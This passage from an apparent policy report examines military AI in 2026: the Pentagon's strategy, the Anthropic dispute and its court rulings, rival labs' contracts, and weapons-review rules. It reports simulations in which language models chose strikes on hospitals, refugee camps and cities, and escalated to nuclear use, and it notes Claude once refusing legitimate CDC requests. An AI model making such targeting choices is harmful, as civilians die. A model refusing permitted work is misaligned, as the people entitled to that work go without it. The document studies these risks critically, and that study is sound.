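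The public text mentions civilians only once, as Pentagon employees. It refers to lawful military uses, so Hegseth was not telling anyone to ignore the law of war, and classified annexes may contain more. But he set deadlines and measurements for speed and none for harm to civilians. A project manager who spends an extra month checking whether software confuses schools with barracks will look slow in the monthly report, which won't show the benefit of the check.

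Much of the strategy concerns ordinary office work. GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to chatbots, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Hegseth's trade-off is probably right for a chatbot that drafts emails, since its mistakes do little damage and people can correct them. But he applied the same trade-off to software that helps plan attacks, and the Navy later repeated it in its own strategy.

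The memo doesn't prove that American leaders are indifferent to civilians. Hegseth wrote that the United States was ahead. A leader in the race model can use its lead to be safer, but he wanted to extend it. That could mean he puts little weight on the harm, or that he thinks losing would be terrible. Either could lead to the same level of safety. In the original model, an enmity of 1 gives a safety of 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2, the same as indifference to outsiders gives at an enmity of 0.4. The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm staff are better evidence of indifference, because keeping those staff would hardly have slowed anything down.

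In its white paper, China's State Council states that "China does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and calls for all relevant weapons to stay under human control. In the same passage, it says that China is developing its military AI in line with global military trends and its own security needs, which in practice could mean matching whatever the United States builds. In March 2026, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticised the "unrestricted application of AI by the military" and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives or dies, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He was answering a question about American AI in Venezuela and Iran, so he had an obvious interest in contrasting China with the United States.

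China has publicly displayed autonomous drones, AI-powered naval weapons and robot dogs, but experts told Euronews that the true extent of its military AI is unclear (*‘AI is the key to global power status’*, 2026). Beijing may sincerely want limits, or may want them mainly for its rival. Washington can't easily tell which, so even a sincere wish for limits does little to slow the race.

Vladimir Putin's statements are closer to Hegseth's. In April 2025, according to the state news agency TASS, he told Russia's military-industrial commission that whoever first masters AI in combat will have an advantage on the battlefield. In January 2026, a week after Hegseth signed his memo, Putin said it was wrong to put up barriers to technology or to avoid decisions "just to be on the safe side", according to Interfax's *Russia should dramatically increase use of autonomous systems* (2026). He was talking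 about autonomous systems in all areas of life, not weapons in particular. The safety problem he raised was hacking, which endangers a system's owner rather than bystanders.

Some of these documents are stronger evidence than others. Hegseth was giving orders to people who have to carry them out, whereas the Chinese white paper is addressed largely to foreigners. Russia and China may have issued similar orders in secret. The United States looks like the most reckless of the three in these documents partly because it publishes more.

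### Three objections to the comparison

The model may exaggerate the danger because unreliable weapons also hurt the armies that use them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list friendly fire among the likely failures, along with "brittleness", a rapid loss of accuracy in conditions that differ from the training data. A system that works in a European forest may fail in a desert. In Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor in Shanghai, says that language models still seriously lack predictability, stability and security.

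This gives an army a selfish reason to test, much like the penalty in the table. If each failure takes away half of what the army hopes to win, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Armies respond to such failures. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later recommended giving the crews more control over the largely automatic system.

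But an army can fix the failures that hurt its own side and leave the others. The Russian developers who used Claude to program a drone swarm protected Russian equipment but apparently not civilians. Software that always recognises its own army's tanks is reliable from the commander's point of view, even if it often mistakes family cars for enemy vehicles. The objection is most convincing for weapons that might start a war by accident or for a general-purpose model with access to military networks, because their failures could endanger the whole country.

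A second objection is that "arms race" is the wrong description. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI did not fit the usual definition, partly because it made up a small share of defence spending. The share has since grown, but the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the Pentagon's 2026 budget request was still only a little over 1 per cent of the total. Many countries are also buying drones because they saw them work in Ukraine, and would do so whatever their rivals bought.

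Scharre nevertheless worried that countries might rush unsafe systems into service. The model requires only that kind of competition over speed, and a badly tested program can be very cheap. The model's assumption that the race has a finish line and a single winner is more doubtful. An army that gets a better drone six months late has usually not lost a war, and it can often copy the design. If second place isn't so bad, e is small and the racers can take more care. Talk of an arms race can increase the danger by persuading officials that coming second would be a disaster.

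The third objection is that armies are too slow to race recklessly. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that American institutions, rather than American technology, hold back military AI, and that adversaries with fewer resources have adapted in deadlier ways. If a weapon takes years to get through testing and procurement, Hegseth may be correcting an excess of caution. Some of his targets are plausible, such as security paperwork that every office repeats for the same software.

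But slow procurement doesn't necessarily protect civilians. A program can wait a year for a network permit without anyone measuring how often its system mistakes civilians for fighters. Issuing the permit faster would harm nobody, but skipping the measurement could harm civilians. Hegseth listed both kinds of check as blockers. In May 2025 he had also ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its staff by about half, which is unlikely to help it test more systems faster.

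### From military demand to the frontier labs

Military competition can also speed up the race among companies to build general-purpose AI, because military and civilian AI use much of the same technology. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the gap between them is unusually small. Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT, an experimental tool for intelligence work, on Llama, a language model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. Scale AI built Defense Llama for the American military on a later version of the same model.

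Direct military spending is probably only a small part of the race between AI companies, which would still compete for customers if the Pentagon bought nothing. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. In his memo, Hegseth puts private investment in American AI at "hundreds of billions" and proposes to use it.

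The buying rules could matter more than the money. If the military prefers suppliers that can deliver a new model within 30 days of release, a company that wants military customers has a reason to release often and avoid long testing. The military's own testers would also have less than a month to find out how each new model fails. A model might pass every test of its coding ability and still be bad at distinguishing a hospital from a headquarters.

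AI's military importance also makes falling behind more dangerous. If a government thinks a rival's better model could decide a war, it will resist rules that might slow its own companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation already warn of losing ground to competitors, and that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. According to TASS, Putin said in April 2026 that Russia needs its own language models to guarantee its security. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) reports that the commission he created to coordinate AI policy includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the security service.

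Some researchers think states should hold back from an AI race out of self-interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a catastrophe more likely and pushes opponents to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when two states would each do better by pausing the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. These arguments are strongest when AI threatens the country that builds it. They give that country much less reason to fix a targeting program whose mistakes kill foreigners, even if the program runs on the same underlying model as the AI that threatens the country itself.

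Proposals in 2026 to slow the leading labs mostly concern how companies build AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would not limit how an army uses a finished model, but they could slow military AI indirectly. If companies released new models later, the Pentagon would get them later too.

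It is less clear whether such limits would apply to a model that a company builds only for the military. A government with the power to block risky training could exempt its own defence projects, and Hegseth's memo suggests that the current administration would be tempted to do so.

Governments can also slow down companies much more easily than they can slow down each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026. The paper leaves verified restraint between countries to a separate paper. The US government can send auditors into an American lab and penalise the lab if it cheats, but it has no such power over the Chinese or Russian army, and China and Russia have none over the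 Pentagon.

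## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and how language models choose targets

In February 2026 the US government told all its agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its language model, Claude, in weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic after the company itself said its product was too dangerous for that use, whereas California restricted Cruise and Waymo because regulators thought the companies' machines were too dangerous.

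### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version called Claude Gov. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review and awarded it a contract in July 2025.

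The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In his January AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and did not reject them on principle. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. His objection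 to mass surveillance did not depend on reliability, because a perfectly reliable model could still threaten Americans' freedom.

Amodei gave no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how far Claude falls short. He also wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly endanger "America's warfighters and civilians", but it is unclear whether he was thinking of foreign bystanders.

The refusal did not affect most of Claude's military work. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. Anthropic allowed this kind of decision support. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, they would not have prevented an attack like the one on the school in Minab, where people approved a target from an outdated record.

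### The ban and the "supply chain risk" label

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger and Claude as essential.

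Anthropic did not give in, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Both men accused Anthropic of putting American lives at risk, and neither mentioned foreign civilians. This fits the survey evidence that danger to a country's own soldiers outweighs most other considerations. The United States went to war with Iran the day after the deadline, while Claude was still on military systems.

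The formal case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that this was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

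Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe he would have done so if he really feared Anthropic would sabotage American forces.

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One law, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, in an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

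Lin also found that the government's technical argument no longer had support. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

The other law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use. In April that court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". The court's comparison did not include the people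 whom the AI might harm.

On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. The company could not switch off an existing model, but it could shape each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and being called a security threat.

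At a hearing in May, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The two judges later formed the majority. Anthropic had raised much the same concern to explain why it kept Claude out of autonomous weapons. If unpredictability is the problem, replacing Claude with another language model does not solve it.

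On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) reports that the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the label under the 2018 law was still in force, but Lin had set aside the one under the 2010 law.

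### Should a supplier set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the future of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made the argument more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over the military's lawful use of it, because commanders then can't be sure what the software will do.

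This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and an army that bought from ten companies might have to follow ten sets of private rules. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An officer facing incoming missiles might not have time to call. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

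But a supplier that declines to sell something does not take over the buyer's decisions. The Pentagon could have bought another model, as both Lin and Amodei said. Suppliers also tend to know more than their customers about how a product fails. Under American law, military suppliers must warn the government about such failures to qualify for the *Boyle* defence. Anthropic warned about the most dangerous use of its product, and the government's response gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet.

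A contract that allows "all lawful uses" also protects civilians only as well as the law does. The law of war sets no number at which civilian deaths become excessive, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. It would be better for Congress to set the limits than to leave them to a contract negotiation. Congress is elected, which answers Hegseth's objection, and a defence secretary could not waive a statute.

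### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It listed three "red lines", under which its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI (2026) said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the promised safety layer "safety theater". The two companies were competing for the same customer, so neither judgement is neutral.

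OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had rejected, but kept some technical control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the model runs only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. This is an obstacle to some weapons, because a drone cut off by jamming can't consult a model in a data centre. Running only in the cloud would not stop the model from helping to choose a missile's target before launch.

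OpenAI has said that the contract also locks in today's laws on autonomous weapons, so looser future rules would not apply. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld review the published wording and conclude from American contract law and 150 years of Supreme Court decisions that it probably doesn't. If they are right, the government could loosen the limit by changing the law, without asking OpenAI.

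In April, Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google had left Maven in 2018 after several thousand employees protested, and it then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. OpenAI and Meta had relaxed their rules on military use in 2024, as Drinkall notes in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter against such a deal the day before Google confirmed it, according to The Next Web, far fewer than had protested in 2018.

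| Company | Uses allowed | Limit on autonomous weapons | Control over safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Most intelligence and military work | No lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only; the company can't see or stop a breach |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No directing of autonomous weapons | OpenAI runs its own safety software in the cloud |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust its filters if the government asks |

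Google's wording is broader than Anthropic's in that it mentions "target selection". But "should not" is weaker than a ban, nobody has defined "appropriate" oversight, and the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses its models, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Built In says the language is similar to that in the deals with OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's terms are harder to assess because they have received much less public scrutiny.

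The comparison also weakens the case against Anthropic. The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on Anthropic because the company might alter its model's guardrails. Days earlier, it had made a deal with OpenAI, which says it will update the safety software while the military is using the model. Under the appeals court's broad reading of the 2018 law, those updates look at least as much like a supply chain risk as anything Anthropic could do. OpenAI, however, had accepted the clause the Pentagon wanted.

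### Does one company's refusal change anything?

Hegseth thought the refusal would change little, and the speed of OpenAI's deal supports his view. Google's withdrawal from Maven also suggests that a refusal may not stop a military project, since the system kept growing under Palantir. The Pentagon is now trying to prevent any single company from obstructing its work. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, told reporters in April that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware.

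Claude was not that easy to replace, though. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove it and kept negotiating after the ban. In April, while the dispute was in court, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. A refusal can therefore delay the military's work or lower its quality, even if another company eventually takes it over.

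The response of other companies matters more than any single refusal, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that four companies could supply AI for a dangerous use and that each has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. If one company is certain to refuse, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. If its example also raises each of the other three companies' chance of refusing to 90 per cent, the chance that at least one agrees drops to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. But if the government punishes the first company and scares the others, so that each has only a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent, slightly higher than the original 94 per cent.

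There are signs of both effects. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and OpenAI publicly promised limits very similar to Anthropic's. In February, Google quietly left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. But every company that signed accepted the "lawful" clause. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Rival executives almost certainly know about that risk.

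The punishment matters because a company that sells to an army already has less reason for caution than a carmaker. After *Koohi*, a bystander's family would struggle to sue it for a death in combat. Its remaining reasons to be careful are mostly conscience, reputation and the opinions of its staff. The Pentagon has now heavily penalized being careful, while a company that agrees to everything faces no comparable penalty if its model kills the wrong people.

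A company might still refuse because it does not want to be responsible for the deaths, even if a rival would cause them anyway. In the arms-race model, this kind of concern slows a racer down. The effect on civilians depends partly on who takes over. If the replacement makes more mistakes than the original model, more civilians could die.

### Drinkall's simulated air war

Language models differ in how they choose targets. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested this in October 2025 with three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave, but the method is still useful.

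In each simulation, the same model played six invented countries fighting an air war over 14 turns. On each turn, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber attacks and 15 kinds of air strike. Five kinds were on military targets such as airbases, five were on dual-use targets, which serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five were on plainly civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. After each turn, the model summarised what had happened, and the countries reacted.

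Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. He gave every dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average from three real attacks in the past decade. An attack on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a city as 221.

He then calculated four measures. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and the dual-use target rate is the equivalent figure for dual-use targets. The mean tolerated casualties are the average expected deaths per strike on either kind of target. The maximum tolerated casualties are the expected deaths from the worst strike in each simulation, averaged over all of a model's simulations.

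| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian target rate | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Dual-use target rate | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean tolerated casualties, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean tolerated casualties, turns 5–9 | 22.9 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Mean tolerated casualties, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

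Every model sometimes attacked plainly civilian targets, which breaks the rule of distinction. These attacks were probably rare. If all six countries took three actions on each of the 14 turns, they made 252 choices, and even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of them. The share would be higher if they took fewer actions. But a military would remove an officer who suggested bombing a hospital once in every few hundred decisions.

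LLaMA made almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini, a difference too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o's average fell between theirs and was not clearly different from either. The three models attacked dual-use targets about equally often. Over whole simulations, mean tolerated casualties were 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. LLaMA also had the highest maximum for tolerated casualties, clearly above GPT-4o's, while Gemini's maximum did not differ reliably from either. The region made little difference.

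The models also accepted more harm as the war went on, with mean tolerated casualties across all three rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This resembles what Downes found about states in wars of attrition, but the cause may be different. Because the same model played all six countries, an aggressive model had to respond to five equally aggressive opponents. That could turn a small difference in aggressiveness between models into a large one by turn 14.

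The mean can also mislead. A model that kills 30 people by hitting one railway station has a mean of 30, while a model that kills 100 people by hitting 20 bridges has a mean of 5. None of the four measures includes a target's military value, so they can't show whether a strike on a bridge was proportionate.

### What simulations can show about real systems

Drinkall presents his results as a comparison between models and warns against using them to predict what a military system would do. Half of the actions on his list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. A model might also treat an invented refugee camp as part of a game and be more careful with real people, while a classified version might have fewer safeguards and be less careful. He had no human players to compare the models with. People might have done badly too, since many of them say in surveys that they would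 accept enormous civilian losses to save their own soldiers.

A person would normally also have to approve a military system's suggestions. That person could easily reject a strike on a hospital, but would find it harder to notice that a model was steadily proposing slightly more harmful strikes, particularly if they had automation bias and dozens of proposals to read.

Other researchers have used different tests. Mavi and colleagues, whose 2025 work Drinkall discusses, gave models openly illegal targeting orders and recorded how often they refused. Refusals are simpler to score, but a model could refuse every illegal order and still propose too many harmful strikes that are arguably legal. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in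 95 per cent of them. Payne was studying escalation between nuclear powers, so his results do not show whether newer models avoid hospitals when choosing targets for conventional bombs. There is still little public evidence of how current models would score on Drinkall's measures.

The differences between models are still a good reason to test them before buying. If two models plan equally well but one picks civilian targets four times as often, an army that cares about civilians will want to know. Such a test needs no aircraft or troops and costs almost nothing compared with a cruise missile. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, which is enough time to run hundreds of simulations. In its January strategy, it does not ask for any such test.

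Drinkall's simulations tell the model exactly what each target is, so they measure whether it is willing to knowingly attack a hospital. A model that never knowingly attacked a school could score well and still recommend a strike like the one at Minab, where the record described a school as a military site. A more relevant test would give the model an old record of a barracks and a recent satellite image of a playground at the same site, and check whether it reports the conflict before recommending a strike.

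## Rules that governments have set for their own autonomous weapons

American law does not set a minimum level of human control over autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, and other governments have similar policies. Such rules are easy to follow in peacetime, but they matter most if they still restrain a government that believes it is losing a war, which is when states tend to accept the most civilian deaths.

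### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the first version of the US directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "killer robots". The timing was mostly a coincidence, because officials had been working on the directive for more than a year. They wanted to prevent accidents and to tell weapons developers what they were allowed to build.

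The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) introduced the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 revision kept it. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase had become central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant. Neither version defines "appropriate". American diplomats defend this by arguing that the right level differs from weapon to weapon. That is reasonable, but leaving the term undefined also lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate for each weapon it wants.

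Michael Horowitz headed the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision of its directive on autonomous weapons. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The revision added a flow chart and a working group to guide developers through the review process. The directive applies only to the Pentagon. The Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes abroad.

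### An imagined drone goes through the review

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires staff to check whether a proposed weapon is exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed or uncrewed vehicles and ships against incoming objects such as missiles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt. A US Army drone that searched for artillery behind enemy lines and attacked any gun it recognised, all without a radio link, would not qualify for any of these exemptions.

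Three officials must therefore approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows enough human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The drone must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask an operator whether to continue. Without a radio it can't ask, so the designers might make it disarm itself after 30 minutes.

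The drone needs a second approval before the army can use it in operations. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The three officials look at test results, operator training and a completed legal review, and confirm that programmers can correct the software quickly if it malfunctions. The army may later want to send the drone into cities or add trucks to its target list. If the change is substantial, both reviews start again.

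The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it sets no maximum error rate. Collateral damage counts as unintended only if it goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A drone that reliably killed five bystanders for every gun it destroyed could therefore meet this requirement, if commanders expected those deaths and lawyers considered them proportionate.

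The army could avoid the senior review by having an operator choose a particular group of guns as the target before each launch, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The drone might still be able to attack on its own, like the Altius drones that Just Security describes, but commanders would not be allowed to use it that way without approval.

"In cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive both reviews. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The general duties to test weapons and review their legality appear in other parts of the directive, so a waiver should not remove them. The 2012 version was clearer because it expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver.

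Since December 2025, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) has required the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and the expected duration. The committees can object but can't veto the waiver, and the weapon may have been in combat for a month before they hear of it.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. As of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through one, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss the review of any specific weapon after the 2023 revision. In a losing war, the deputy secretary could waive the senior review, since the waiver exists for that situation.

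### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The Pentagon has to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

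The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines control as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Horowitz saw "a lot more continuity here than change", according to Breaking Defense. But the memorandum also criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It mentions reducing harm to civilians as a benefit of AI but does not require it. Its section on accountability is about Americans' free speech and privacy.

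Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Senators have tried to change this. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), in the Arms Control Association's magazine, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the senior review into law and require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The committee largely supported autonomous weapons, however, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

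The House version leaves more to the Pentagon but covers more kinds of software. It calls for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or otherwise materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover Maven, which the directive doesn't. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call for the directive itself to treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon. They also write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and want the United States to experiment faster because Russia is learning from every attack.

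Neither chamber's version had become law by the start of December 2026. A statute would restrain a desperate government somewhat better than a directive does, though Congress could still repeal it.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether any treaty bans it. They judge its normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder a civilian with it. The United States never joined the Protocol but has carried out similar reviews since the 1970s.

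Each government reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Usually only military lawyers, engineers and senior officials see it. Only a minority of the Protocol's more than 170 members are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews.

A drone's software may change every few weeks after its review, while a conventional bomb stays much the same. Suppose reviewers want 95 per cent confidence that a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 encounters. The drone must then complete about 3,000 test encounters without a mistake, because a drone that erred once in 1,000 encounters would do so only 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 50 encounters a day, the test takes 60 days. If programmers update the software every two weeks, they will have released four newer versions by the time the reviewers finish.

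Even a small software update can matter, since training a weapon to recognise a newly camouflaged truck might also make it attack tractors. But freezing the software would leave known mistakes uncorrected, and the directive requires that programmers be able to fix weapons quickly. It requires tests after software changes, in simulation where feasible, and a new senior review only if the changes are substantial. This is a sensible compromise, although a simulation can reveal a mistake about tractors only if it includes them.

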